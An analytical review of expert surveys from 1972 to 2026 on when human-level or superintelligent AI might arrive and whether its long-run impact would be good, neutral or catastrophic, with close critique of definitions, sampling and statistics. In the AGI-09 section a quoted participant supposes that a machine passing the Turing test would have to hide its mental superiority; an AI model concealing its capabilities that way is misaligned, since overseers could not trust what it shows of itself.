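# Expert surveys on the impact of advanced AI, from human-level to superintelligent systems

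## What the surveys ask and what divided opinion means

Since 2009, researchers have polled specialists in artificial intelligence (AI) about a future in which machines do most human work as well as people, or far better. The researchers usually ask by what year such machines will exist and how they would affect humanity in the long run. Experts answer the second question by assigning probabilities to a very good outcome, a neutral one, and a catastrophe.

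Some pollsters described an AI system that could stand in for a typical worker, while others described one that would beat every worker at every task. How do experts' probabilities of good, neutral and bad outcomes change if they assume a stronger system?

We might expect experts to give neutral outcomes less probability when they are asked about more capable machines. A machine with the abilities of an ordinary office worker might leave human life roughly as it was. A machine that outdoes everyone at everything probably wouldn't, so experts who assume one should move probability from the middle of the scale towards both ends. This is hard to test, partly because the polls use one name for several kinds of machine, and partly because a group can put a lot of probability on both ends of a scale even when all its members agree.

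### One label, several machines

*Machine Intelligence Survey* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011) reports a poll of conference participants about "human-level machine intelligence". It defines this as a system that can substitute for humans in virtually all cognitive tasks, including those that need scientific creativity, common sense or social skills. The definition does not require the system to do physical work, such as bricklaying.

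Bostrom dropped the phrase "human-level" for his next survey, with the philosopher Vincent Müller. Müller and Bostrom (2016) explain in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that the notion is elusive and puts some respondents off. They coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) instead and defined it by behaviour, requiring the machine to manage "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. One expert still replied that they could not say what a typical human is. Müller and Bostrom also had second thoughts about "most", which could mean most of the professions on a list or the professions that most working people are in. For example, a machine that could drive, clean, cook and serve in shops could do the jobs of a great many workers but only a few of the occupations on a list.

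The longest series of surveys comes from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists rounds in 2016, 2022, 2023 and, most recently, 2024, all among researchers who publish at the leading AI venues. For the first round, Grace, Salvatier and colleagues (2017), in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*, deliberately made Müller and Bostrom's definition stricter. Their HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". According to Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues' *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, the journal article on the 2022 and 2023 rounds, respondents were also told to ignore aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as being accepted on a jury, and to consider whether the machines are feasible, regardless of what anyone does with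 them. The December 2024 round still used the every-task standard, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press account.

Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) use a fourth definition in *Forecasting AI Progress*, which reports their 2019 survey of conference authors. They asked new respondents about machines that can collectively do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median human paid to do them. People who had answered in 2016 got the older every-task wording again. The paper abbreviates both as HLMI, with the H standing for "human" or "high" depending on the definition.

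| Survey | Term | Range of work | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2011 | Human-level machine intelligence | Virtually all cognitive tasks | Can substitute for humans |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | HLMI | Most human professions | At least as well as a typical human |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2019 | Human-level machine intelligence | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks | Better than the median human paid to do the task |
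| Grace and colleagues, for AI Impacts, from 2016 | HLMI | Every task | Better and more cheaply than human workers |
| Müller and Bostrom, 2012–2013 | Superintelligence | Most professions | Greatly surpasses every human |

The definitions in the table differ in both breadth (how much of human work the machine covers) and margin (how far ahead of people it is), so they don't quite form a scale with superintelligence at the top. Suppose a machine far surpassed every human lawyer, chemist and accountant, and did the same in most other professions, but could not wire a house. It would count as a superintelligence for Müller and Bostrom but fail AI Impacts' test for HLMI. A machine that was slightly better and slightly cheaper than human workers at every task would pass AI Impacts' test, but it would not be a superintelligence.

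AI Impacts' definition of HLMI is stronger than Müller and Bostrom's. A machine that meets it can also do most professions at least as well as a typical human, which is all that Müller and Bostrom's definition requires. AI Impacts also asked respondents about an even stronger assumption, in a separate question on how likely it is that AI will be vastly better than humans across all professions two years and thirty years after HLMI.

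The table records the pollsters' definitions, but the experts may have pictured something looser. AI Impacts also asked when all *occupations* would be fully automatable. This sounds like nearly the same event as machines doing every task, but respondents' forecasts for it were more than sixty years later. Grace and colleagues say they do not know what accounts for the gap.

### The five-outcome question

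The question about consequences has had the same format since 2011. Each expert divides 100% probability among five outcomes: extremely good, on balance good, more or less neutral, on balance bad, and extremely bad. Müller and Bostrom described the worst option as "existential catastrophe", roughly an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. AI Impacts gives rapid growth in human flourishing as an example of the best outcome and human extinction as an example of the worst.

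Sandberg and Bostrom simply asked how positive or negative the ultimate consequences of creating such a machine were likely to be. Müller and Bostrom put a sentence in front: assume, for the purpose of this question, that HLMI "will at some point exist". AI Impacts kept the sentence. It turns the answer into a conditional forecast, a probability given that something else happens:

$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{HLMI}) = \frac{P(\text{bad and HLMI})}{P(\text{HLMI})}$$

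An expert might give HLMI a 40% chance of ever existing, and an 8% chance of existing and turning out extremely badly. If the question tells her to assume that HLMI will exist, her answer for "extremely bad" is 8 divided by 40, or 20%. Without that assumption, she might answer 8% and put most of the rest under "more or less neutral", because a machine nobody builds does neither harm nor good. Readers could not then tell from her neutral answer whether she doubted that HLMI would ever exist or believed that it would not matter much. The assumption prevents this confusion. It also means that experts can answer the same question whether they expect HLMI in twenty years or two hundred.

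In its extinction question, AI Impacts asks for the probability that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, without assuming that HLMI will arrive. An expert can therefore give a low answer just because they think HLMI is unlikely. One version limits the forecast to the next 100 years, so answers also depend on when experts expect HLMI.

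The assumption leaves open almost everything people argue about, including who builds the machine, what it is for, whether its makers can control it, and how governments respond. Timing still matters too, because an expert who thinks an early arrival would be more dangerous than a late one has to weigh the possible dates before giving a single number.

The awkward leftover is superintelligence. The assumption sets a minimum level for the machine and no maximum, and the question is about the long run. An expert who expects human-level machines to give way to far stronger ones has to include the stronger ones in her answer:

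$$P(\text{bad} \mid \text{HLMI}) = P(\text{bad} \mid \text{HLMI, S})\,P(\text{S} \mid \text{HLMI}) + P(\text{bad} \mid \text{HLMI, no S})\,P(\text{no S} \mid \text{HLMI})$$

where S means that superintelligence follows. Imagine two experts who agree that the chance of a bad outcome is 30% if superintelligence follows and 10% if it doesn't. The first thinks it 80% likely to follow, so she answers 26%. The second thinks it 20% likely, so he answers 14%. They have the same opinion of each machine and give different answers to a question about one of them.

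Sandberg and Bostrom's survey asked explicitly about "human-level (and beyond human-level)" intelligence. Müller and Bostrom's question did not explicitly go beyond human level, but they printed the results under the heading "The impact of superintelligence", which suggests that they read the answers as covering whatever comes after HLMI. The experts assumed a machine that can do most jobs about as well as a typical person, and each allowed for as much superintelligence as he or she thought likely. A reader who takes the heading literally will wrongly think that they all assumed a superintelligence. Comparisons between the two levels are probably less informative as a result, because the answers about the weaker machine already include some of the expected impact of the stronger one.

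The assumption is also becoming outdated. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, a Romanian news article, 22.3% of the 103 AI researchers polled by the publication Cybernews in October 2026 thought that artificial general intelligence (AGI) already exists. Cybernews defined AGI as a system that handles a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, which is a lower bar than AI Impacts sets for HLMI. Still, asking the respondents who think AGI exists to assume that such a system "will at some point exist" would not remove any doubt.

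### Two ways for a panel to be divided

Suppose the experts in a survey give, on average, a 50% chance to an "extremely good" outcome and a 50% chance to an "extremely bad" one. They may be sharply divided, with some confident of a good outcome and others of a bad one, or they may all think both outcomes are equally likely. The averages would be the same in both cases.

To tell them apart, we need to assign a number to each outcome. The simplest scale for the five options runs from −2 (extremely bad) through 0 (neutral) to +2 (extremely good). Zhang and colleagues similarly report an expected value for their respondents, which falls between neutral and "on balance good", and Grace and colleagues rank individual respondents by a weighted sum of their probabilities.

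Each expert $i$ has a mean $m_i$, the sum of the scores, each multiplied by the probability the expert gave it. It measures how good the expert expects things to be overall. Each expert also has a variance $v_i$, the average squared distance of the scores from that mean, weighted by the same probabilities. An expert who is certain of one outcome has a variance of 0, and an expert who splits 50–50 between the extremes has a variance of 4, the largest the scale allows.

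Now pool the panel by averaging everyone's probabilities for each outcome. The pooled answer has a mean $M$ and a variance of its own, and the variance splits exactly in two:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within persons} + \text{variance of the persons' means}$$

For any one expert, the average squared distance of the scores from the panel's mean $M$ equals $v_i + (m_i - M)^2$. The cross term is zero because the expert's own scores average to $m_i$. Averaging over the panel gives the formula. Its first term measures *spread within a person*, or how widely each expert spreads probability across the outcomes. The second measures *spread between people*, or how far apart the experts' expectations are.

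Three imaginary panels, in which nobody uses the middle options, show how little the pooled answer gives away:

| Panel | What the experts answer | Average variance within persons | Variance of the persons' means | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Everyone gives 50% to each extreme | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | Half are certain of the best outcome, half of the worst | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| C | Half give 80% to the best and 20% to the worst; the other half the reverse | 2.56 | 1.44 | 4 |

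All three panels report 50% "extremely good" and 50% "extremely bad". The experts in panel A agree with each other, so only new information about the world could change their minds. In panel B, half of the experts are wrong, and it would be well worth finding out what each side thinks the other has missed. The experts in panel C disagree less sharply than those in panel B, and all of them are quite unsure.

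Real respondents seem fairly similar to panel A. Sandberg and Bostrom found that answers clustered at both extremes, and traced the pattern to individuals who gave strong weight to both. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 64% of respondents gave some probability to each extreme. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the figure includes people who gave each extreme only 1%. But it is consistent with the remark by Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in the study's preprint, that a single axis from optimism to pessimism is too simple for these views.

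The same arithmetic shows how assuming a stronger machine might change the average forecast without making experts disagree. Suppose every expert on a panel assigns probabilities of 10, 20, 40, 20 and 10% to the outcomes of a weak system, from best to worst, and 30, 15, 10, 15 and 30% to those of a strong one. The neutral share falls from 40% to 10%, and the combined share of the two extreme outcomes rises from 20% to 60%. The variance rises from 1.2 to 2.7, but all of it is within each expert's forecast, because the experts agree with one another in both cases. Calling them "increasingly polarised" would be false, even though the averages are consistent with that description.

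Readers need the individual answers to separate the two kinds of spread. Müller and Bostrom print the mean for each option, which gives only the total variance, but they also put their raw data online. Medians give less information. The five medians that Zhang and colleagues report add up to 75%, because the median respondent for one option may not be the median respondent for another. In a panel like B with six optimists and five pessimists, the median would be 100% for the best outcome and 0% for the worst, so the summary would not show that there were any pessimists.

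Scoring outcomes in equal steps from −2 to +2 makes extinction only twice as bad as an outcome that is bad on balance, which few people would defend. The formula works for any scores, but the size of each part depends on which scores are chosen.

A more serious problem is that two experts can have the same mean but very different expectations. Suppose half of a panel is certain that advanced AI will be neutral, while each member of the other half gives equal odds to triumph and catastrophe. Every member's mean is 0, so the means have no spread, even though one half thinks the technology hardly matters in the long run and the other thinks it decides everything. This disagreement is visible only in the full set of individual answers. Asking about a stronger system might settle it, if the neutral half hold their view because they picture a weak machine.

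"More or less neutral" is also ambiguous. It could mean that not much happens, or that enormous benefits and enormous harms roughly cancel. One of Sandberg and Bostrom's participants suggested that extremely good and extremely bad consequences might coexist, with great benefits and an extraordinary need for control. The five-outcome question has no option for such a future, so one expert might split it between the extremes while another who imagines the same future might count it as neutral.

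## Two conference polls, 2009 and 2011

In 1972, 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near machine intelligence answered a poll about where their field was heading. Donald Michie of the University of Edinburgh published some of the results the following February in *Nature*, in "Machines and the Theory of Intelligence". About half of those who answered a question on the risk of an ultimate "takeover" of human affairs by intelligent machines called it "negligible". Most of the others called it "substantial", and a few chose "overwhelming". Yet most of the scientists expected success in machine intelligence to enhance human intellectual and cultural life rather than let it atrophy.

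Some of them probably held both views, but Michie gives no breakdown. He also doesn't say how many people answered the takeover question, how strong a machine they had in mind, or what counts as "substantial", which might mean 5% to one person and 40% to another. AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* adds that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll. He was certainly interested in the subject, and in June 1972 he organised a small conference on Lake Como about the social implications of machine intelligence, as Powell recounts in *The ‘artificial intelligentsia’ and its discontents* (2023). He offered the poll only as a sample of subjective opinion, because he saw no objective basis for a forecast.

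### The 2009 poll at AGI-09

In March 2009, Ben Goertzel, Seth Baum and Ted Goertzel put a longer set of questions to 21 people at AGI-09, a conference in Washington, DC for researchers working directly on AGI, and this time the respondents gave probabilities. *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011) takes its method from expert elicitation, a structured way of getting numerical judgements from specialists, and in particular from a study of how aerosols affect the climate.

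Eleven of the 21 worked or studied at universities, six of them as PhD students. Most of the others did research at companies or independent organisations, and one was a patent attorney. All but four said they were actively doing AI research. People who attend such a conference usually already think AGI is worth working on, and AI Impacts warns in its *AGI-09 Survey* that they are probably unusually optimistic about how soon it will come.

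The questionnaire had four milestones: an AI that solves problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of about nine), one that passes the Turing test by holding a conversation well enough to be taken for a human, one that does Nobel-quality science, and one that is superhuman. The researchers asked when each milestone would be reached, but asked about harm at only one. For the question on impact, Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel write in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (2010), their magazine summary of the results, they "focused on the 'Turing test' milestone specifically". The results therefore don't allow a direct comparison of the consequences the same people expected from weaker and stronger machines.

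Each expert estimated the probability of a negative outcome for humanity for each of three possible builders of the first AI to pass the Turing test: an open-source project, the United States military, and a for-profit private company. Opinions "diverged wildly", according to the summary. Four experts put the chance of a negative outcome above 60% whoever built the AI. Only four gave the same number for all three builders, so most of the group thought the risk depended partly on who built it first.

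The comments suggest why. Several experts worried mainly about the AI itself, and others about misuse by the people who would control it. Someone worried about misuse has an obvious reason to give different numbers for an army and an open-source project. Someone worried about the AI itself might do so too, if they think one of the two would be more careful, but Goertzel and colleagues don't report how the two worries related to the numbers. None of the comments in their summary compares the danger of a machine that passes the Turing test with that of a superhuman one.

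We can learn little about neutral outcomes from the answers either, because the experts gave only the probability of a negative one. An expert who answered 30% might have expected a very good outcome in the other 70% of cases, or a neutral one. It is also unclear how bad an outcome had to be to count as negative. AI Impacts describes the outcome in the questionnaire as "strongly negative-to-humanity", while the caption of the published graph has only "negative-to-humanity". One participant predicted that within thirty years computers would do virtually all the work of doctors, lawyers and programmers for pennies an hour, and that AGI would probably eliminate almost all of today's decently paid jobs. Goertzel and colleagues call this disruptive but not necessarily bad. A respondent who disagreed could have counted it as a negative outcome without expecting a catastrophe.

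Different kinds of machine could meet even the single milestone of passing the Turing test. Some participants asked which version of the test was meant, and the researchers told them to think of an hour-long one, because a chatbot might pass a five-minute test by cheating. AI Impacts concludes that the researchers had ordinary social conversation in mind. Müller and Bostrom instead take them to assume that the test captures all of human intelligent behaviour and nothing else.

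The participants also disagreed about the order of the milestones. One thought Nobel-quality science would be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that passed the test would already be far better than people at some things and would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities". Another pointed out that an AI might pass a third-grade exam through better language processing, without being as intelligent as a third-grader. They all agreed only that the superhuman milestone would come last or at the same time as others. So an expert who expected the Turing test and superhuman AI to arrive together was estimating the risk from a superhuman machine, while one who expected decades between them was judging something weaker, at least at first. We can't tell how much of the wild divergence in risk estimates comes from this.

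Müller and Bostrom note that the poll was not anonymous and that its response rate is unknown. A researcher who signs a form saying that their own field has a 70% chance of harming humanity takes a small social risk, so some respondents may have lowered their estimates.

### The 2011 Winter Intelligence poll

On 16 January 2011, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute polled attendees at the institute's conference on machine intelligence. They got back 35 anonymous paper forms, a response rate of about 41%. Six of the respondents were philosophers, eight worked in AI and robotics, eight in computer science and engineering, and the rest in fields from neuroscience to literature and business. On a five-step scale of how much they had thought about the subject, from "not at all" to "major research focus", their average answer was close to "minor research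 focus".

Sandberg and Bostrom tell readers to take the results "with a large grain of salt". They describe the poll as informal, the group as self-selected and the questionnaire as limited. They also mention that some participants came in visiting groups whose members probably thought alike. Several people with the same outlook provide little more information than one of them would, so the effective sample is even smaller than the number of responses. The poll is also not fully independent of the 2009 one because, according to Müller and Bostrom, many of the same people attended both conferences.

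Sandberg and Bostrom gave these participants the five-outcome question, so they could say how likely they thought good and neutral outcomes were, which the AGI-09 respondents could not. The answers peaked at "extremely good" and "extremely bad". According to Sandberg and Bostrom, this was because individuals gave strong weight to both, not because the participants were split into two opposing camps.

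Sandberg and Bostrom don't print the individual forms, but their statistics offer a partial check on whether the participants split into two camps. They calculated correlations between pairs of answers, using 17 variables, which matches the number of separate numerical or multiple-choice answers on the form. If there had been two camps, those who gave a high probability to "extremely good" would have given a low one to "extremely bad", and the two answers would show a strong negative correlation. Sandberg and Bostrom count 120 pairs (17 variables make 136, but the difference hardly matters), of which about six would pass the usual 5% significance test by chance alone. They therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of comparisons. With 35 forms, a correlation then has to be stronger than about 0.56 in either direction to count as significant.

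Only three pairs passed, and the pair of extremes was not among them. That fits Sandberg and Bostrom's account but doesn't quite prove it. Anyone who put nearly all their probability on "neutral" gave little to either extreme, so a few such people would push the correlation upwards and could hide a moderate division between optimists and pessimists.

Why would one person expect both a triumph and a catastrophe? The AGI-09 answers suggest a reason. The 2011 outcome question did not fix who would build the machine, so each participant had to average over the possible builders:

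$$P(\text{bad}) = \sum_{b} P(\text{builder } b)\,P(\text{bad} \mid \text{builder } b)$$

Suppose a participant thinks that a machine built by the military would end in disaster and one built by a university would be wonderful, but has no idea which will build one first. Her answer will have two peaks even though she is confident about each case. The participants were unsure about the builder. In a separate question they mostly named industry, academia and the military, with no statistically significant difference among the three. Some of them may have been just as unsure about what a given builder's machine would do.

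Sandberg and Bostrom write that the AGI-09 estimates of risk had a broad spread and no consensus, "similar to this survey". The results are less alike than this suggests. The spread in 2009 reflected disagreement between experts, who each gave one number per builder, whereas the 2011 peaks came largely from people who were themselves unsure.

A true-or-false question can hide this kind of uncertainty altogether. Later in 2011, James Barrat and Ben Goertzel emailed people who had attended the AGI-11 conference and asked whether AGI, "however I define it", would be a net positive event for humankind. Mills's *AGI-11 survey* reports that 60 of the more than 200 registrants replied, and about 85% of them chose "true". An expert might give 60% to an extremely good outcome, 5% to a neutral one and 35% to an extremely bad one. In the Winter Intelligence poll, she would add to both peaks. At AGI-09,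 she would have given a 35% chance of harm, a fairly worried answer. At AGI-11, she might well have chosen "true", like most respondents. Many respondents to the AGI-11 poll complained in their comments about its structure and suggested more or different options.

Sandberg and Bostrom also compared the answers of philosophers, AI and robotics researchers, computer scientists and everyone else. They found no significant differences in views on the likely outcomes, who would build the machine or what type of AI it would be, and they conclude that views "did not link strongly" to formal background. The groups were too small for this to be strong evidence. If the answers within each field had a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, the averages of two groups of eight would have to differ by about 30 points to be significantly different. Sandberg and Bostrom also merged the four groups into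 two larger ones and still found no significant differences, which rules out a very large gap but not a moderate one.

### Later dates and neutral outcomes

The form covered human-level machines and anything beyond them in a single question, so we can't tell from the two peaks whether people expect more extreme outcomes from more capable machines.

The strongest of the three correlations, at 0.8, was between the year by which participants saw a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence and the probability they gave to neutral consequences. Participants who named later years gave neutral consequences more probability. That correlation is very high for opinions about the distant future. One explanation is that people who expect AI soon also expect it to go far beyond human level, and so think a neutral result unlikely, while people who expect slow progress imagine a less powerful machine.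 This would be modest, indirect support for the idea that people give fewer neutral answers about stronger systems.

But one or two people could have produced the whole effect. The median answer for the 10% date was 2028, three-quarters of the answers were about 2030 or earlier, and the latest, apart from "never", was 2080. In a hypothetical group of 32 participants, half say 2020 and half 2030, and in each half eight people give "neutral" 5% and eight give it 15%. The correlation between date and neutrality is then zero. Adding one person who says 2080 and gives "neutral" 80% raises it to 0.82. The Bonferroni correction doesn't prevent this, because it adjusts only for the number of comparisons. Sandberg and Bostrom report the correlation without saying how much it depends on a few late dates.

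The same suspicion applies to the other two correlations. One, of 0.66, is between neutral outcomes and the belief that the builder will be something "other" than the organisations listed on the form. Suggestions for that box included the finance industry and an accident in a narrow AI project, and participants generally gave it low probabilities, so a few people may well have driven the result. The other, of 0.64, is between open-source development and extremely good outcomes. Participants may have thought open projects safer, or hopeful people may just have been hopeful about both. The AGI-09 researchers used a better method, which was to ask each expert to compare the builders directly.

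It would also be reassuring if neutrality had correlated with later dates at the 50% and 90% levels, but neither correlation passed the correction. However, some answers at those levels were so late (the latest were the years 3050 and 10,000) that they could have hidden a real pattern as easily as a single late answer can create a false one.

Even if the link is real, it may have more to do with the wording of the question than with the strength of the machine. The wording left open whether human-level machines would ever exist. Two of the 35 participants thought them impossible, and another three put the chance that they would ever exist between 50% and 90%. Doubters like these had reason to name a late date and to favour "more or less neutral", whatever they thought such a machine would do.

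## The Müller and Bostrom survey of 2012–2013

Müller and Bostrom ran their survey online between November 2012 and May 2013. They told respondents to assume that HLMI would exist, so that those who doubted it was feasible would not answer neutrally for that reason, as some may have done in 2011. For each of four groups of experts, the survey provides a full set of outcome probabilities and an estimate of how likely superintelligence was to follow HLMI. However, the wording of the outcome question leaves it unclear whether the experts were judging HLMI or superintelligence.

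### Who answered

Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people and counted 170 responses, a rate of 31%.

| Group | People invited | Responses | Response rate | Knew the organisers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 88 | 43 | 49% | Yes |
| AGI | 111 | 72 | 65% | Yes |
| EETN | About 250 | 26 | 10% | Mostly not, they assume |
| TOP100 | 100 | 29 | 29% | Mostly not, they assume |

The PT-AI group had attended a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI that Müller organised in Thessaloniki in October 2011. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* describes them, based on the list of speakers, as a fairly even mix of philosophers, computer scientists and others, such as cognitive scientists. Müller and Bostrom say that most of them do no technical work and that they often distrust claims of easy progress in AI.

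The AGI group came from two Oxford meetings in December 2012, one on building AGI and one on its impacts and risks. Müller and Bostrom hosted the first, organised the second, announced the poll in person and sent it out about ten days later. Most of this group do technical work, but they believe AI research should return to the goal of general intelligence.

EETN is the Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence, which admits only published researchers. TOP100 consists of the hundred most-cited living authors in AI, according to the database Microsoft Academic Search. They are older than the average academic, and many work in the United States.

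PT-AI and AGI supplied 115 of the 170 responses, so any average over the whole sample mostly reflects people who attended a conference that Müller or Bostrom helped to run. Some people belonged to more than one group, and Müller and Bostrom sent them one questionnaire but counted their answers once for each group. The four group counts add up to 170, so anyone who replied as a member of two groups is also counted twice in the total.

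Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who had criticised AI research since the 1960s and a keynote speaker at the Thessaloniki conference, refused to take part, writing: "I wouldn't think of responding to such a biased questionnaire." He thought any discussion of imminent superintelligence was misguided. To find out whether other non-respondents felt the same, Müller and Bostrom picked 28 of them at random, 11 from PT-AI and 17 from TOP100, and pressed them by personal email to reply. The three who did gave dates for HLMI that did not suggest non-respondents expect it later. But three people are too few to be sure, and those who reply when pressed may be less hostile to the survey than those who don't. Müller and Bostrom compared only the dates, so we don't know how the remaining non-respondents would have judged the consequences.

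The invitation may also have influenced the answers. Müller and Bostrom coined the term HLMI to avoid words that would associate the survey with a particular camp, such as "singularity" or "artificial general intelligence". But in their letter to the TOP100 group, they said the results would appear in Bostrom's forthcoming book and gave its title, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*.

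### The step to superintelligence

Respondents gave a median probability of 10% that superintelligence would exist within two years of HLMI, and 75% that it would exist within thirty. Müller and Bostrom conclude that experts think a fast takeoff is unlikely but see a significant chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI.

The experts disagreed widely about the thirty-year figure. The mean was 62%, well below the median, because a minority gave very low answers. The standard deviation was 35 percentage points, where the maximum possible with that mean is about 49. The group medians ranged from 50% in TOP100 to 90% in AGI. The four groups agreed more closely about when HLMI itself would arrive, with medians between 2040 and 2050 for the year by which it would have an even chance of existing.

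In their abstract, Müller and Bostrom write that experts expect systems to move on to superintelligence in less than thirty years. This describes the AGI group well, but the typical TOP100 respondent thought a move that fast was as likely as not.

### Which machine the outcomes belong to

The five-outcome question came next. It told respondents to assume only HLMI, and asked about the impact on humanity "in the long run". These are the mean answers, in per cent:

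| Group | Extremely good | On balance good | Neutral | On balance bad | Extremely bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PT-AI | 17 | 24 | 23 | 17 | 18 |
| AGI | 28 | 25 | 12 | 12 | 24 |
| EETN | 31 | 30 | 20 | 13 | 6 |
| TOP100 | 20 | 40 | 19 | 13 | 8 |
| All | 24 | 28 | 17 | 13 | 18 |

Müller and Bostrom also posted results on PT-AI, a website named after the conference, where the overall outcome figures are slightly different. They are 26, 30, 20, 15 and 19%, which add up to 110%, while those in the published paper add up to 100%. The online total would be too high if each average skipped people who had left that option blank, but the site doesn't explain the discrepancy.

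These numbers appear in the paper under the heading "The impact of superintelligence". In *Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2014), a chart of the same answers has the caption "Overall long-term impact of HLMI", which is closer to what respondents read. Still, some respondents might have answered about superintelligence. The whole questionnaire was on a single web page, and respondents estimated how likely HLMI was to lead to superintelligence immediately before they answered the question about long-run outcomes.

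The answers cover both HLMI and whatever stronger machines the experts thought would follow, so we can't infer from them what the experts would expect if they knew that superintelligence was coming, or knew that it was not. Müller and Bostrom nevertheless conclude that superintelligence is "quite possibly bad for humanity", citing the 31% probability that respondents gave to the two bad outcomes together.

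That 31% only loosely constrains the chance of a bad outcome given superintelligence. Treat the panel as one expert who holds its mean opinions, including a 62% chance of superintelligence within thirty years of HLMI. If every bad outcome happened in a future with superintelligence, the chance of a bad outcome given superintelligence would be 31 divided by 62, or 50%. If every bad outcome happened in the other 38% of futures, it would be zero. The panel's averages are consistent with any value in that range. This calculation leaves out superintelligence that arrives more than thirty years after HLMI, which "the long run" includes and the survey did not measure.

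### What respondents had in mind

Müller and Bostrom published the respondents' comments, some signed and some anonymous, in PT-AI's *Questionnaire Experts Comments*. The commenters are not a representative sample, but they imagined very different machines. The roboticist Wolfram Burgard expected "extremely smart systems that will assist us in numerous ways", especially in transport, manufacturing and home automation, and had no fears about them. Another respondent pointed out that a bundle of narrow programs, such as one for medical diagnosis and another for legal work, might meet the definition of HLMI without being generally intelligent. David Davenport thought it more likely than not that superior machines would replace humanity altogether.

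One comment, by C. D. Spyropoulos, comes close to the idea that people expect more extreme outcomes from stronger machines. He believed that digital machines could take over only specific tasks within human professions, but that biological computers might one day act and think much more like humans. He could not foresee whether the results would be "extremely good or bad". The prospect frightened him, but he attributed his fear to the difficulty of controlling biological computers, so the kind of machine may have mattered to him as well as its strength.

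The comments also show that two people could use the same outcome category for opposite opinions, or different categories for the same future. Davenport called the replacement of humanity "probably a good thing", comparing it to the step from Neanderthals to *Homo sapiens*. In the questionnaire, "extremely bad" meant existential catastrophe, which would normally include human extinction, so his comment doesn't show whether he counted that future as extremely bad or as good. Bill Hibbard worried that AI would let a small group dominate everyone else, and did not think extinction was the main danger. One person might call such domination bad on balance, while another might call it a catastrophe if it lasted forever.

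Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training machines by reward), objected that the outcome question neglected the "compared to what" problem. An expert who expects disaster without HLMI might rate a mediocre future as good, while one who compares the same future with today's world might rate it as bad. Sutton also rejected the idea that HLMI would have a single impact on humanity, because people differ over what is good.

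Tom Ziemke, a cognitive scientist, thought it odd to make non-believers assume that HLMI will exist, and asked whether this would make the answers very hard to interpret. About 18% of respondents indicated such disbelief by ticking "No method will ever contribute to this aim" in a list of research approaches, although only two people said that HLMI would never reach even a 10% chance of existing.

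A respondent with no idea which outcome to expect might give each of the five 20%, which would put 40% on the two extremes. The PT-AI, EETN and TOP100 groups gave the extremes less than that on average. The PT-AI averages are nearly even, at 17% to 24% for every option. Perhaps many people in this group had no idea, or they held firm but opposing views that averaged out. So a group can give the extremes substantial probability without many of its members being convinced that HLMI would transform the world.

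### Did groups that expected superintelligence give more extreme answers?

If people expect more extreme outcomes from stronger machines, groups that thought superintelligence more likely should have put more probability on the extremes. At first glance, they did. The final column below is arithmetic, the sum of the two columns before it:

| Group | Superintelligence within 30 years of HLMI (median) | Neutral (mean) | Extremely good (mean) | Extremely bad (mean) | Extreme outcomes (sum) |
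|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI | 90% | 12% | 28% | 24% | 52% |
| PT-AI | 60% | 23% | 17% | 18% | 35% |
| EETN | 55% | 20% | 31% | 6% | 37% |
| TOP100 | 50% | 19% | 20% | 8% | 28% |

The AGI group was highest on both measures and TOP100 lowest on both, and the two rankings differ only in the order of PT-AI and EETN. This is limited support, because a match this close would happen by chance one time in six. Four groups can be ranked in 24 ways, and four of those match a given order with at most one pair of neighbours swapped.

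Most of the pattern also comes from the AGI group. Among the other three groups, the median chance of superintelligence varies by only ten percentage points, and the neutral share runs against the pattern. PT-AI respondents thought superintelligence slightly more likely than EETN and TOP100 respondents did, yet they gave neutral outcomes the most probability.

PT-AI and EETN gave almost the same total probability to the two extreme outcomes, but PT-AI split it about evenly, while EETN put five times as much on "extremely good" as on "extremely bad". Müller and Bostrom noted a divide between the "theoretical" groups, PT-AI and AGI, and the "technical" ones, EETN and TOP100. The divide is mainly over how good or bad the outcome would be. PT-AI gave a total of 41% to the two good outcomes and 35% to the two bad ones, while EETN gave 61% and 19%.

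Even a perfect match between the columns would have more than one explanation. We can treat each group as a single expert who holds the figures in the table. The groups might all think that a future with superintelligence has a 55% chance of an extreme outcome, and differ mainly over whether superintelligence is coming. This would produce the totals in the table if the AGI group thought that a future without superintelligence had a 25% chance of an extreme outcome, EETN 15%, PT-AI 5% and TOP100 1%. But the totals would be exactly the same if each group thought extreme outcomes equally likely with and without superintelligence.

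We can narrow the range only for the AGI group. That group thought superintelligence 90% likely, so nearly all of its answer about outcomes must concern futures with superintelligence. Its chance of an extreme outcome given superintelligence must therefore be between 47% and 58%. For TOP100, the same calculation allows anything from 0 to 56%. Both ranges are rough because they combine a median with a mean and ignore superintelligence that takes longer than thirty years.

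The way the groups formed could also explain the pattern. People who expect superintelligence have a reason to go to a conference on AGI, and so do people who think AI will bring triumph or disaster. If the Oxford meetings attracted both, the AGI group's averages would be high on both measures even if the two opinions were unrelated. The group's members had also just attended meetings that dealt partly with the impacts and risks of AGI. Members of EETN got the questionnaire through a mailing list four months later, and 90% of them didn't answer.

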